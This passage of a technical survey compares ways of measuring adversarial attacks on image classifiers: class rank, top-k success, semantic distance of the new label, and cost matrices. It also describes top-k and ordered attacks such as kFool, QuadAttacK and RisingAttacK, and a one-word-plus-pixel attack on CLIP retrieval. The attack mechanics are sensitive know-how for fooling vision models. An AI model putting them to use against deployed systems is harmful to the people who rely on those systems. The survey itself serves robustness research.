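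With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, plain I-FGSM with RCE reaches the maximum ICR of 1,000 on that model, while MI-DI-TI with CE reaches 807. But MI-DI-TI with CE has the higher ICR on all five target models, for example 221 against 72 on DenseNet-121. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and CW as the loss, adding MI, DI and TI lowers the ICR on the surrogate from 637 to 632 but raises it on ResNet-50 from 27 to 70.

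This fits Zhang and colleagues' description of the added techniques as a kind of regularisation. The techniques make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate, an effect that rank on the surrogate doesn't measure. An attacker could therefore use that rank to choose a loss, but not to choose between plain I-FGSM and MI-DI-TI.

The earlier confound may also affect the comparison of losses. RCE's logit direction never changes, so the pixel gradients might change sign less often and more pixels might reach the limit, which would give its perturbations a larger L2 norm. This is a guess, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the norms for each loss.

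### Targeted attacks that never succeed

For targeted attacks, where a low ICR is better, Zhang and colleagues used 200 steps and compared CE and RCE with Po-Trip, a loss for targeted transfer. Po-Trip pulls the logits towards the target class, using a measure called the Poincaré distance, and pushes them away from the true class. The results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate were:

| Attack and loss | DenseNet-121: ASR@1 | ICR | Inception v3: ASR@1 | ICR |
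|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, CE | 0.5% | 321 | 0% | 607 |
| I-FGSM, Po-Trip | 1.6% | 236 | 0% | 582 |
| I-FGSM, RCE | 3.9% | 161 | 0% | 560 |
| MI-DI-TI, CE | 38.2% | 22 | 3.4% | 246 |
| MI-DI-TI, Po-Trip | 55.3% | 14 | 6.7% | 215 |
| MI-DI-TI, RCE | 70.2% | 5 | 9.3% | 157 |

On Inception v3, none of the three plain attacks ever put the target class first, so ASR@1 can't distinguish them, but their mean ICRs differ (607, 582 and 560). This order was informative, because the three losses kept it once MI-DI-TI made the attack strong enough to succeed on some images.

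These ranks are still poor in absolute terms, since a random order would put the target class at 500.5 on average. Zhang and colleagues don't report where the target classes ranked before the attack. If they chose the targets at random, the mean rank on clean images would also be about 500, and the plain attacks would have made it slightly worse. An attack can therefore have a lower ICR than another without having moved the target class up.

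Success rates near zero are common for this pair of networks. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), targeted I-FGSM with the logit loss succeeded on 0.0% of images after 10 steps and on 0.1% after 400. We can't tell from those rates alone whether the extra 390 steps had any effect. The best combination of methods in that test reached 19.6%.

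The targeted results also weaken the claim that attacks that are stronger on the surrogate transfer better. On the surrogate, ResNet-50, MI-DI-TI with Po-Trip put the target class first on every image, compared with 98.9% for RCE. RCE was slightly weaker on the surrogate by both ASR@1 and ICR, but it transferred better to all five other networks. However, all the losses were close to perfect on the surrogate, so neither measure could show much difference between them.

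The better targeted attack by ASR@1 is sometimes the worse one by ICR. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, MI-DI-TI with Po-Trip succeeded on 17.8% of images on ResNet-50, against 15.7% with CE. But its mean ICR was 84, slightly worse than 79 for CE. The same happened on three of the other four target models. Po-Trip must have left the target class further from first place than CE did on many of the images where it failed. An attacker who needs the exact class would still prefer Po-Trip, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that lower ranks mean little to someone who cares only about the predicted label.

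### The winner on CIFAR-10 depends on the measure

The untargeted results on CIFAR-10 show a clearer reversal. Zhang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on a ResNet-50 surrogate and tested the images on four other networks. On VGG19, the results were:

| Loss | ASR@1 | ICR |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 98.4% | 5.04 |
| CE | 98.4% | 5.24 |
| RCE | 96.1% | 6.80 |

With ten classes, a random order gives a mean rank of 5.5. On average, CW and CE leave the true class slightly closer to first place than that, while RCE pushes it closer to last. But RCE also leaves the true class in first place on 3.9% of images, compared with 1.6% for CW. On the other three networks, RCE again has the highest ICR and the lowest ASR@1, though the gaps in ASR@1 are under one percentage point.

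CW is the better choice here for an attacker who wants any wrong answer. RCE is probably better for pushing the true class into the bottom half of the list, although Zhang and colleagues don't report ASR@5 for this test. They write that the CIFAR results follow the same trend as those on ImageNet, which is true of ICR but not of ASR@1. On CIFAR-100, RCE scores higher than CW on both measures. For example, against ResNet-20, RCE has an ASR@1 of 97.7% and an ICR of 48, compared with 94.0% and 22 for CW.

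### Who reports rank

Zhang and colleagues argued that top-1 transfer rates had become saturated, and urged researchers to report the ICR, especially for untargeted attacks. Gu and colleagues listed it as a measure of transfer in their 2023 survey, but it has not become standard. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares more than a hundred attacks by top-1 error alone. It ends with a list of neglected problems that includes unfair comparisons, outdated model weights, unsaved image files and computing costs, but not the choice of success measure.

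The benchmark can get around saturation without measuring rank by including harder target models. Two of the strongest untargeted attacks, OPS and DeCoWA, score 98.8% and 98.7% on VGG-16, but 90.6% and 59.8% on a vision transformer. This works less well for targeted attacks. On a network trained to resist adversarial images, 24 of the 25 targeted results are 0.3% or lower. The ICR could show whether any of those attacks came close to succeeding.

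Some newer papers on targeted attacks also report a top-5 rate, which gives some idea of how close the failures came. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, the target class ranked second to fifth on about 28% of ImageNet images, based on the gap between the top-1 and top-5 rates, and these images made up most of the failures. The published transfer results for ICR still seem to come mainly from Zhang and colleagues' own paper.

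Top-k success is more common in research on image-text retrieval, where a model ranks captions by how well they match an image, or images by how well they match a caption. The 2026 *On Success and Simplicity*, which shares a title and one author with the logit-loss paper but is otherwise unrelated, reports how often a correct match leaves the top 1 or top 10. It calls these rates R@1 and R@10, but retrieval researchers normally use those names for the share of correct matches inside the top k.

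The paper introduces an attack called SimVLA, which changes one word of the caption and perturbs the image by at most 2/255. It compares SimVLA with earlier attacks, including SA-AET, on 1,000 images with 5,000 captions. The surrogate was a model called ALBEF and the target was a version of CLIP. The success rates for finding captions were:

| Attack | ALBEF (surrogate), k = 1 | ALBEF, k = 10 | CLIP, k = 1 | CLIP, k = 10 |
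|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-AET | 97.1% | 91.9% | 37.8% | 11.0% |
| SimVLA | 94.8% | 83.1% | 52.5% | 17.6% |

On CLIP, even SimVLA pushes the correct caption out of the top ten only about a third as often as it pushes it out of first place. If CLIP ranked the captions at random, about 99% of the correct matches would fall outside the top ten. Reporting only k = 1 would overstate the damage for a user who sees ten results.

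The table also shows a case where top-k strength does not transfer. SA-AET is stronger than SimVLA on the surrogate, and its lead grows from about two points at k = 1 to nearly nine at k = 10, but SimVLA is stronger on the target at both values of k.

A second test in the paper supports the same conclusion. An earlier attack, SGA, changes the caption, then the image, then the caption again. Leaving out the last stage made the attack slightly weaker on ALBEF, as measured by the similarity between image and caption, but raised its success rate on CLIP from 32.4% to 35.7% at k = 1. At k = 10, the rate rose only from 8.6% to 8.8%. The paper interprets this as overfitting to the surrogate.

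### Supplements that measure the image

Other proposals to supplement ASR measure an attack's effect on the image instead of its effect on the ranking. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) studies medical images with seven models, seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. It records the L2 norm of each perturbation and two measures of image quality. One of these, structural similarity (SSIM), compares local patterns in the clean and attacked images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

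Across the vision transformers, the L2 norm correlated strongly with SSIM (−0.96) but hardly at all with ASR (0.01). Curl and colleagues conclude that ASR alone is inadequate and that evaluations should report several measures.

The conclusion is reasonable, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers used models trained on ImageNet without training them further on the medical images, and counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. A model that guessed at random among the nine tissue types in one of the datasets would be wrong 89% of the time with no attack. Errors that the models would have made without an attack would explain why a budget 16 times larger made so little difference to ASR, and why six of the seven attacks had transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%.

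*ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks deepfake detectors, combines success and image quality in one number:

weighted ASR = (sum of SSIM over the images where the attack succeeds) / N

An attack that succeeds on 90% of images with an SSIM of 0.8 scores 0.72, the same as one that succeeds on 80% with an SSIM of 0.9. The paper treats this score as a secondary diagnostic and also reports ASR and SSIM separately, so readers can tell such cases apart.

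Class rank could not replace this measure for a detector that only decides between "real" and "fake". The true class can only rank first or second, so the mean ICR equals 1 + ASR@1 and adds no information.

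## Which wrong labels the attacks produce

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, and neither ASR@k nor ICR records which label it produced. NLOR gives the new label's rank on the clean image, but not its meaning. Researchers who examined the labels found that many were closely related to the correct class. Many ImageNet photos also show several objects, so the new label may correctly name another object in the photo.

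### An audit of 289,244 transferred images

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) used seven networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers. They took the 19,025 validation photos that all seven classified correctly, computed attacks on one network (the surrogate) and tested the altered images on the others (the targets). The attacks were PGD, with up to 50 steps and a budget of 38/255, and CW, with a margin κ of 20. Both attacks pushed the surrogate toward a chosen class, but any wrong label from a target counted as a success.

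The attacks succeeded 289,244 times, 173,549 with PGD and 115,695 with CW. For each success, Ozbulak and colleagues checked where the target model had ranked the new label on the clean photo. It was in the top three in 59.6% of cases and in the top five in 71.1%. The correct class ranked first on every clean photo, so that 71.1% comes from only four of the 999 wrong classes per photo. PGD and CW gave almost the same figure.

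The paper's text gives 215,717 top-five cases, which would be 74.6%, but its table gives 71.1%. That percentage would match 205,717 cases, so the text probably has one wrong digit.

Ozbulak and colleagues used a PGD budget more than twice the usual 16/255 because they wanted many images that transferred. They checked the images at every step and stopped an attack once it had succeeded, which favours labels just across the nearest boundary. Those labels usually ranked high before the attack. Running all 50 steps with such a large budget might produce more distant labels, and therefore a figure below 71%.

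### Dogs usually stay dogs

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. Ozbulak and colleagues used the tree to count how often the new label belonged to the same group as the correct one. The "by chance" column in the table below shows the share expected if the attack picked one of the 999 wrong classes at random.

| Group | Classes | New label in same group | By chance | New label in clean top 5 |
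|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog family | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Cat family | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Group size explains only part of the pattern. The cat family and electronic equipment groups have 13 classes each, but the labels for attacked cat photos stayed within their group four times as often as those for electronic equipment.

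For mechanisms, nearly two-thirds of the new labels were among the top five for the clean photo, but almost none were other mechanisms. A label can rank high on the clean photo without being close in meaning to the original. This may be because photos of artefacts often show other objects that have their own classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* found that missing labels explain a larger share of top-1 errors for artefacts than for living things.

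Dog photos also strongly affect the overall success rate. They made up 13% of the source images but 18% of the successes, because each one yielded about 21 successful attacks, compared with 15 for the average photo. Swaps within the dog family accounted for about one in six successes in the audit.

### Measuring how far the label moved

In 2020, Mopuri and colleagues proposed two measures of the distance between the old label and the new one. The first, QI-Wup, uses the Wu-Palmer similarity of two classes in WordNet:

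Wup(a, b) = 2 × (depth of closest shared ancestor) / (depth of a + depth of b)

The similarity is close to 1 if the two classes separate only near the bottom of the tree. An attacked image scores 1 if the similarity between its old and new labels is below 0.7, and 0 otherwise. QI-Wup is the average of these scores.

The second measure, QI-Vis, uses the classifier's last layer, which holds a list of weights for each class. Mopuri and colleagues treat each list as the network's template for that class and measure the visual similarity of two classes by the cosine between their templates. An image scores 1 if the cosine is below 0.1.

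The thresholds differ because WordNet similarities are generally higher, and even brain coral and jackfruit have a Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.46. About 95% of class pairs fall below each threshold, so a randomly chosen wrong label would score about 0.95 on average. An image that keeps its label scores 0, so both averages mix how often an attack succeeds with how far it moves the label. An attack scores 0.5 if it produces distant labels on half the images and fails on the rest, or if it always succeeds but produces distant labels only half the time.

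DeepFool and CW generally caused the least semantic confusion, as expected of attacks that mostly swap the top two classes. Universal perturbations, which tend to move many photos into a few "sink" classes, caused more than attacks computed for each image. Under one universal attack, GoogLeNet's labels for all 50,000 validation images came from only 17% of the classes.

FR@K ranks these attacks differently, placing PGD above both universal attacks on all four networks. Used alone, it would make PGD look more damaging.

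The two similarity measures can also disagree. When DeepFool made the network confuse brain coral with jackfruit, the labels were far apart in WordNet, but their visual similarity was 0.23, well above the threshold, so only QI-Wup counts this as a serious error. "Visual" similarity here means that the network's weights for the two classes are similar, not that the classes look alike to people. Classes with similar weights also tend to get similar logits, so QI-Vis is less independent of rank than QI-Wup.

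Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, use a measure with no threshold. Their Dissimilarity Metric sorts all classes by how closely each class's weights match those of the correct class, then records how far down this list the predicted label appears. The average is 0 if every prediction is correct and would be about 0.5 if the labels were random.

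Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran five targeted attacks on three networks, using CLIP to choose the target class most or least similar to the correct one. The attacks changed the label on 83.0% of images with similar targets and 77.5% with dissimilar ones, but the average dissimilarity rose from 0.13 to 0.31. They also criticise WordNet as a source of similarities because many distant classes get the same score, some branches are less detailed than others, and someone has to match each class to the tree by hand.

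### What rank cannot see

Suppose two attacks change the label of a photo of a beagle. The first ranks all 129 other dog-family classes above "beagle", putting it in 130th place. The second ranks "fire engine" first and "beagle" second. The first attack is far stronger by ICR, and only it succeeds at k = 100. But someone who only wants to know whether the photo shows a dog would get a wrong answer only after the second attack.

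It is unclear how often real attacks produce the first outcome. Ozbulak and colleagues report the new labels but not the correct class's new rank, while most rank studies report that rank but not the labels. Researchers could find out by recording the rank of the highest-placed class from the correct family, which is 1 after the first attack and 2 after the second.

*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) applies a similar idea to images generated from text. It replaces each label with a broader WordNet category, and the attack succeeds only if the classifier's prediction falls outside that category.

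Attacks can also target distant labels directly. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, used photos of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. They measured the severity of an error by the height of the two species' closest common ancestor, so confusing two species of the same genus scores 1. One of their attacks takes the highest logit in each larger group and is designed to push the image out of the correct group. The errors it caused were 0.86 to 1.67 levels more severe than those caused by PGD, but it changed fewer answers, so ASR@1 would rank it below PGD.

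### Photos with several correct labels

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of ImageNet's labels. Seven trained annotators, who could consult AI models' predictions, relabelled all 50,000 validation photos. They found multiple valid labels for 33.3% of the photos, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier efforts. The figure is higher partly because the annotators at first labelled every object they could find. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photos that show no ImageNet class.

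About 39% of the photos have at least one valid label that differs from the official one, based on counts published by Volkov and colleagues. An attack on any of these photos can score a false success under ASR@1, as in the change from "ox" to "barn". The actual inflation must be smaller, because the attack has to produce one of those valid labels. It is probably largest for attacks like DeepFool, which move the image to the nearest class, and smallest for universal perturbations. Neither Ozbulak and colleagues nor Mopuri and colleagues measured it.

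A stricter version of ASR@1 would remove the problem:

ASR@1 with all valid labels = (number of images i with C(xᵢ + δᵢ) not in Lᵢ) / N

Here Lᵢ is the set of valid labels for image i. It should contain equivalent classes, since ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer". Photos with no valid label have to be left out.

ASR@5 allows for some ambiguity, but it can be too strict or too lenient. One photo with the official label "computer mouse" has eight valid labels, including "desk", "computer keyboard" and "T-shirt". ASR@5 would count an attack as a success if it moved "computer mouse" to eighth place, even if all seven labels above it were correct.

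But few photos need all five places. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) counted labels from an earlier effort that covered 46,837 of the photos. Over 99% of those had fewer than five valid labels, and 84% had only one. ASR@5 therefore also leaves out many plain errors. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* bases its warning about top-5 accuracy on a similar finding for clean photos. When the official label was in the top five but not first, the network had confused two objects in the same photo in only a relatively small fraction of cases.

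Anzaku and colleagues proposed setting k for each photo to its number of valid labels. They used this to measure the accuracy of 315 networks, but it would also work for attacks. If a photo has k valid labels, including the official one, only k − 1 other labels can be correct. So if the official label falls below place k, at least one wrong label must rank above it, and ambiguity alone can't explain the fall. The rule still misses some errors, because an attack on a photo with two valid labels could put a wrong class first and leave the official label second.

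None of these corrections changes the beagle example. The other breeds that rank above "beagle" are simply wrong, even if they are close.

### Should every label change count the same?

Ozbulak and colleagues call many of the errors in their audit "plausible misclassifications" and ask whether they should count as adversarial successes. The case for counting them is that the attack hasn't changed what the photo shows, so a robust network should give the same answer before and after. The developers of a general-purpose classifier also can't know how people will use it. Confusing two mushrooms is a small error in WordNet, but in an app for foragers it may be worse than calling a mushroom an umbrella. And ASR@1 doesn't depend on a threshold or a set of error weights that a researcher could choose to favour their own method.

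Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, argue the other side. In security, they write, only some errors are worth anything to an attacker. Passing off a malicious program as harmless does more damage than the reverse. They record the harm in a cost matrix C, with one entry for each pair of correct and wrong classes. A simple way to apply this to attack results is

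mean cost = (C[y₁, ŷ₁] + … + C[y_N, ŷ_N]) / N

where ŷᵢ is the predicted class after the attack, and correct predictions cost nothing. If every error costs 1, the mean cost equals ASR@1. If errors within a family are free, it is the share of images that leave their family. QI-Wup and QI-Vis also fit this form when the clean prediction is correct, with a cost of 1 for dissimilar pairs. But both treat a swap the same in either direction, so they can't express the difference between the two errors in the malware example.

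Zhang and Evans use a more cautious version for defences. It adds up the costs of all the wrong classes that their method can't rule out within the budget, whether or not a particular attack reaches them.

The main difficulty is choosing the costs. With 1,000 classes, the matrix has 999,000 entries for errors. Zhang and Evans concede that their test sets of handwritten digits and small photos have no obvious costs. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) warns that costs may be hard to quantify, and uses made-up but plausible values in its experiments. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) proposes assigning zero cost to any error that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause.

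Some researchers avoid the question of which wrong labels count by testing only targeted attacks. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021) does so partly because changing a label from German shepherd to Doberman may not be a meaningful success. However, if targets are random, about 13% of dog photos get another dog-family class as their target. Targeted success rates also exclude serious errors that miss the target. When Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran FGSM with the least similar targets according to CLIP, it reached the target on at most 1% of images but changed the label on 88% to 94%.

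Neither side's measure can replace the other's. ASR@1 is the better default for comparing the general robustness of networks, preferably with all valid labels taken into account. For a system with a known use, a cost matrix is worth the trouble, even a crude one that only separates harmful errors from harmless ones. Other purposes call for other measures:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable measure |
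|---|---|
| Does the network keep its answer? | Fooling rate |
| Is the new answer wrong? | ASR@1 with all valid labels |
| Has the correct class left a list of five suggestions? | ASR@5 |
| How far has the correct class fallen? | ICR, or ASR@k for many values of k |
| Is the new label a different kind of thing? | Share of images that leave their family, or QI-Wup |
| How distant is the new label by the network's own weights? | Dissimilarity Metric or QI-Vis |
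| How much harm would the errors do in a given use? | Mean cost |
| Can the attacker get a particular answer? | Targeted ASR@1 |

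## Attacks designed to clear the top k, and proofs that limit them

The ranks reported so far mostly come from ordinary attacks, whose losses do not involve k. Researchers ran the attack and then checked the rank of the true class. Other attacks are designed around k and continue until the true class has left the top k, or until chosen classes fill it. Certified defences come with proofs that no attack within a given budget can push the true class out of the top k.

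### Evaluating at rank k and optimising for it

An attack can improve by its own standard and get worse at rank k. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-50 with a short search (30 steps for each trial weight) and a long one (1,000 steps). They recorded how often the true class stayed near the top, which gives these results:

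| Search | Top-1 success | True class outside top 3 | Outside top 5 | Outside top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 99.9% | 63.1% | 49.5% | 33.7% |
| 1,000 steps | 100% | 28.1% | 13.0% | 3.9% |

With random targets, the longer search cut the mean L2 norm of the perturbation from 1.27 to 0.52, which is the attack's aim. But it also left the true class much higher in the list, with a mean rank that Zhang and Wu report as 2.6, compared with 20.4 before. The shares in the second row imply a mean of at least 3.06, so Zhang and Wu probably counted ranks from zero.

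An attack designed to push the true class out of the top k needs an objective that depends on k. One option is the logit of the kth-highest wrong class minus the logit of the true class. This difference is positive exactly when at least k wrong classes outrank the true one. When k = 1, it is the CW loss.

### How kFool works

DeepFool stops at the first boundary it crosses. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, extended it to larger k. The difficulty is that a step towards one class's boundary can move the image away from another's. Their attack, kFool, looks for a direction that approaches k boundaries at once:

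1. Sort the classes by logit and take the k highest wrong classes.
2. Approximate the network by a linear function, as DeepFool does. For each of the k classes, this gives an estimated distance dᵢ to the boundary where that class draws level with the true one, and a unit vector uᵢ that points straight at the boundary.
3. Add the unit vectors and move the image along their sum.
4. Check the new ranking, and repeat if the true class is still in the top k.

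The size of the move in the third step is

step = (d₁ + … + d_k) / ‖u₁ + … + u_k‖² × (u₁ + … + u_k)

At k = 1 this is d₁u₁, the same kind of step that DeepFool takes. Tursynbek and colleagues describe the k boundaries as the nearest ones, but their algorithm selects classes by logit. Those classes may not have the nearest boundaries, because the distance to a boundary also depends on the gradients.

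For example, suppose k = 2 and the two boundaries are at right angles, each at a distance of 1 from the image. The formula then gives the step (1, 1), which moves the image to the corner where all three classes have equal scores. Its length is 1.41, compared with 1 for reaching a single boundary.

If the distances are 1 and 3, the step is (2, 2), which leaves the image 1 past the first boundary and 1 short of the second. In a linear network kFool would get stuck there, because the two signed distances sum to zero and the next step has zero length. Real networks have curved boundaries, so the sum is rarely exactly zero. kFool uses the absolute value of the sum, so any remainder moves the image further in the same direction.

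In practice kFool nearly always reaches its goal. Tursynbek and colleagues compared it with DeepFool and with FGSM, which they tuned to fool each network on about 90% of images. The table shows how often the originally predicted class left the top of the list on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset and threshold | DeepFool | FGSM | kFool, k = 3 | kFool, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
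| MNIST, outside top 2 | 0% | 43.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, outside top 3 | 0% | 22.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, outside top 5 | 0% | 6.2% | 9.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, outside top 1 | 100% | 89.2% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, outside top 5 | 0% | 43.7% | 5.0% | 99.6% |

On ImageNet, kFool with k = 5 moved the class out of the top five on 99.8% of images.

kFool stops as soon as it has cleared the top k, so the version built for k = 3 rarely clears the top five. On CIFAR-10, FGSM beats that version at the top-5 threshold by 43.7% to 5.0%, but its perturbations are about 13 times as large. The rank that kFool reaches mainly reflects the k that the researcher chose, so it says little about the attack's strength.

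### The budget needed for a given rank

A better question for such attacks is how large a perturbation they need. For each image and each k, there is a smallest perturbation that moves the true class below place k:

εₖ(x) = smallest ‖δ‖ for which the rank of the true class on x + δ is greater than k

The size εₖ(x) never shrinks as k increases. For an attack that always found the smallest perturbation, ASR@k at a budget ε would be the share of images with εₖ(x) no larger than ε. Zhang and colleagues (2022), who measured the rank at a fixed budget, therefore described the same relationship as Tursynbek and colleagues, who measured the budget needed for a fixed rank.

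Fixing the rank avoids the saturation of ASR@1 and suits attacks like DeepFool, which are designed to find small perturbations. But an attack may not find the smallest perturbation, so the size of the one it finds is only an upper bound on εₖ.

Tursynbek and colleagues measured size as a relative norm, the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image, averaged over the dataset. With versions of both attacks designed for the L∞ norm, the results were:

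| Dataset | DeepFool (k = 1) | kFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3277 | 0.6659 (k = 3) | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0122 | 0.0279 (k = 3) | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 0.0024 | 0.0061 (k = 5) | 2.5 |

On ImageNet, pushing the correct class out of the top five takes a perturbation about two and a half times as large as changing the top prediction does. The larger perturbation is still only 0.6% of the image's norm.

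The perturbations needed to clear a larger k may be smaller than the ones kFool finds. In a separate test on ImageNet, perturbations from the L2 version of kFool had a relative norm of 0.0043, while a CW attack adapted to k = 5 needed only 0.0022. The CW attack took 33.3 seconds per image, compared with 0.68 seconds for kFool. So kFool is a fast way to estimate the perturbation size a larger k requires, but it overestimates that size by a factor of about two.

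Tursynbek and colleagues also used kFool to compare networks. With k = 5, it needed larger perturbations on networks trained to resist PGD than on ordinary networks. That training used only top-1 attacks, so the resistance it produces seems to extend to the next few ranks.

### One perturbation for every image

kFool also has a universal version. It goes through a set of training images, applies kFool to each one that still has its original class in the top k, and clips the running total to the budget. Tursynbek and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photos for this and tested the result on another 40,000, with k = 3 and an L∞ budget of 10 on the 255 scale. The original class left the top three on 67.2% of images for ResNet-18, 73.2% for VGG-16 and 85.5% for MobileNetV2.

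An older universal attack built with DeepFool reached 66.0%, 68.8% and 80.3% at the same threshold, although DeepFool alone never cleared the top three on MNIST. A likely reason is that the universal procedure adds up steps from many images until it has used its whole budget, so the perturbed images no longer end up just across a boundary. Designing the attack for k = 3 added only one to five points. The new perturbation cleared the top three on 15% to 42% of images when applied to networks other than the one used to compute it.

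### Filling the top k with chosen classes

Some attackers care which classes replace the true one. A targeted attack can then have either of two stricter goals, for a list of K target classes t₁ to t_K that excludes the true class:

Set-based: the top K classes after the attack are t₁ to t_K, in any order

Ordered: the new rank of tᵢ is i, for every i from 1 to K

Both goals imply that the true class has left the top K, but the reverse isn't true. The difference in difficulty is enormous. If an attack put ImageNet's 1,000 classes in random order, it would meet each success rule with K = 5 this often:

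| Success rule | Chance in a random order |
|---|---|
| True class outside the top 5 (untargeted ASR@5) | 99.5% |
| One target class inside the top 5 (targeted ASR@5) | 0.5% |
| Five chosen classes fill the top 5, in any order | 1 in 8.25 trillion |
| Five chosen classes fill the top 5, in a set order | 1 in 990 trillion |

An ordered success rate of 60% is therefore not a weaker result than an untargeted ASR@5 of 99%. The ordered rule also does not measure how far the true class falls. With K = 5, a success counts the same whether the true class ends up sixth or last.

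Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) argue in *QuadAttacK* that an ordered attack could be harder to notice. Their example is a tool that sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay treatment might replace "very high" with the ranked list "moderate, low, minimal". A less careful attack might produce "low, very high, minimal", which looks suspicious because the levels are out of order.

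The argument is plausible for labels with a natural order, but the experiments don't test it. Paniagua and colleagues chose their targets at random. For a photo of an agama, a kind of lizard, the target list begins with sea cucumber, barrow and odometer. Anyone who read that list would know something was wrong. The experiments measure how much control an attacker can gain over the ranking, not whether people or detectors would notice.

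### Three ordered attacks

Zhang and Wu introduced the ordered goal in 2019, along with an attack called adversarial distillation. The attack first sets the probabilities that the attacker wants the network to output. The first target gets a logit of 10, and each later target gets 0.3 less than the one before. The other classes get lower logits, which can depend on how similar their names are to those of the targets. The attack converts these logits to probabilities, then changes the image to bring the network's output close to them, with a penalty for large perturbations.

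On ResNet-50 with five random targets and the short search, adversarial distillation succeeded in 80.7% of cases, compared with 29.3% for a CW attack extended to ordered targets. With the long search, both reached 100%, but adversarial distillation had a smaller mean L2 norm (1.35 against 2.16). Adversarial distillation needed a norm of 0.47 to put one random class first, so controlling five places in order took nearly three times the perturbation.

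The choice of targets also affects the size of the perturbation. When Zhang and Wu used the five wrong classes that already ranked highest on the clean image, the L2 norm fell to 0.65. With the five lowest classes it was 1.47, close to the value for random targets, as expected since most random targets out of 1,000 classes start far from the top.

Adversarial distillation often fails completely for K above 10. Paniagua and colleagues attributed this to optimizing a hand-designed loss instead of the actual goal. In their five-class example, the attacker wants the order 2, 3, 1 and the network ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The targets are already in the right relative order, but the extended CW loss doesn't preserve it, so the next step could move class 1 above classes 2 and 3.

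QuadAttacK instead keeps the goal as a list of inequalities between logits:

z₂ > z₃, z₃ > z₁, z₁ > z₄, z₁ > z₅

The logits are weighted sums of image features, so these inequalities are linear in the features. QuadAttacK looks for the closest set of features that satisfies all of them. This is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that existing software can solve. The attack then changes the pixels to bring the image's features nearer to that solution, and repeats both steps.

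With a budget of 60 steps and ten targets, QuadAttacK succeeded on ResNet-50 in 99.8% of cases, compared with 10.0% for adversarial distillation. With K = 20 targets, its success rate was 25.5% on ResNet-50, 59.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B and 91.8% on DenseNet-121.

The attack that changes the features least does not necessarily change the pixels least. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) addressed this with RisingAttacK, which works on the pixels directly. At each step, it approximates the logits as a linear function of the pixels and looks for the smallest pixel change that satisfies the inequalities. An image has 150,528 pixel values, but under this approximation the best change is always a combination of fewer than 200 directions. RisingAttacK computes those directions from the gradients, so it has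 a much smaller problem to solve.

RisingAttacK also changes what it minimises. Until it reaches the required order, it minimises the change from the current image, which gets it there quickly. It then minimises the distance from the clean image to shrink the perturbation.

### RisingAttacK's figure of merit

Paniagua and colleagues compared RisingAttacK with QuadAttacK on 1,000 ImageNet photos, with five random target lists for each photo and each K. They combined success rate and perturbation size in one number, the figure of merit (FoM). For attack A against attack B, it is

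FoM = (ASR of A / ASR of B) × average of (norm of B / norm of A)

The average covers the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that A is better overall. With 60 steps, the success rates and the FoM for RisingAttacK against QuadAttacK were:

| K | ResNet-50: QuadAttacK | RisingAttacK | FoM | ViT-B: QuadAttacK | RisingAttacK | FoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 2.2 | 100.0% | 93.9% | 3.2 |
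| 5 | 99.7% | 95.6% | 3.3 | 99.8% | 57.1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 91.3% | 99.4% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 83.4% | 83.1% | 3.1 | 78.3% | 98.6% | 2.8 |
| 30 | 20.8% | 66.4% | 6.5 | 32.7% | 95.3% | 3.2 |

RisingAttacK extends the range of K that an attacker can control. At K = 30, it succeeds about three times as often as QuadAttacK on both networks. Its perturbations are also usually smaller.

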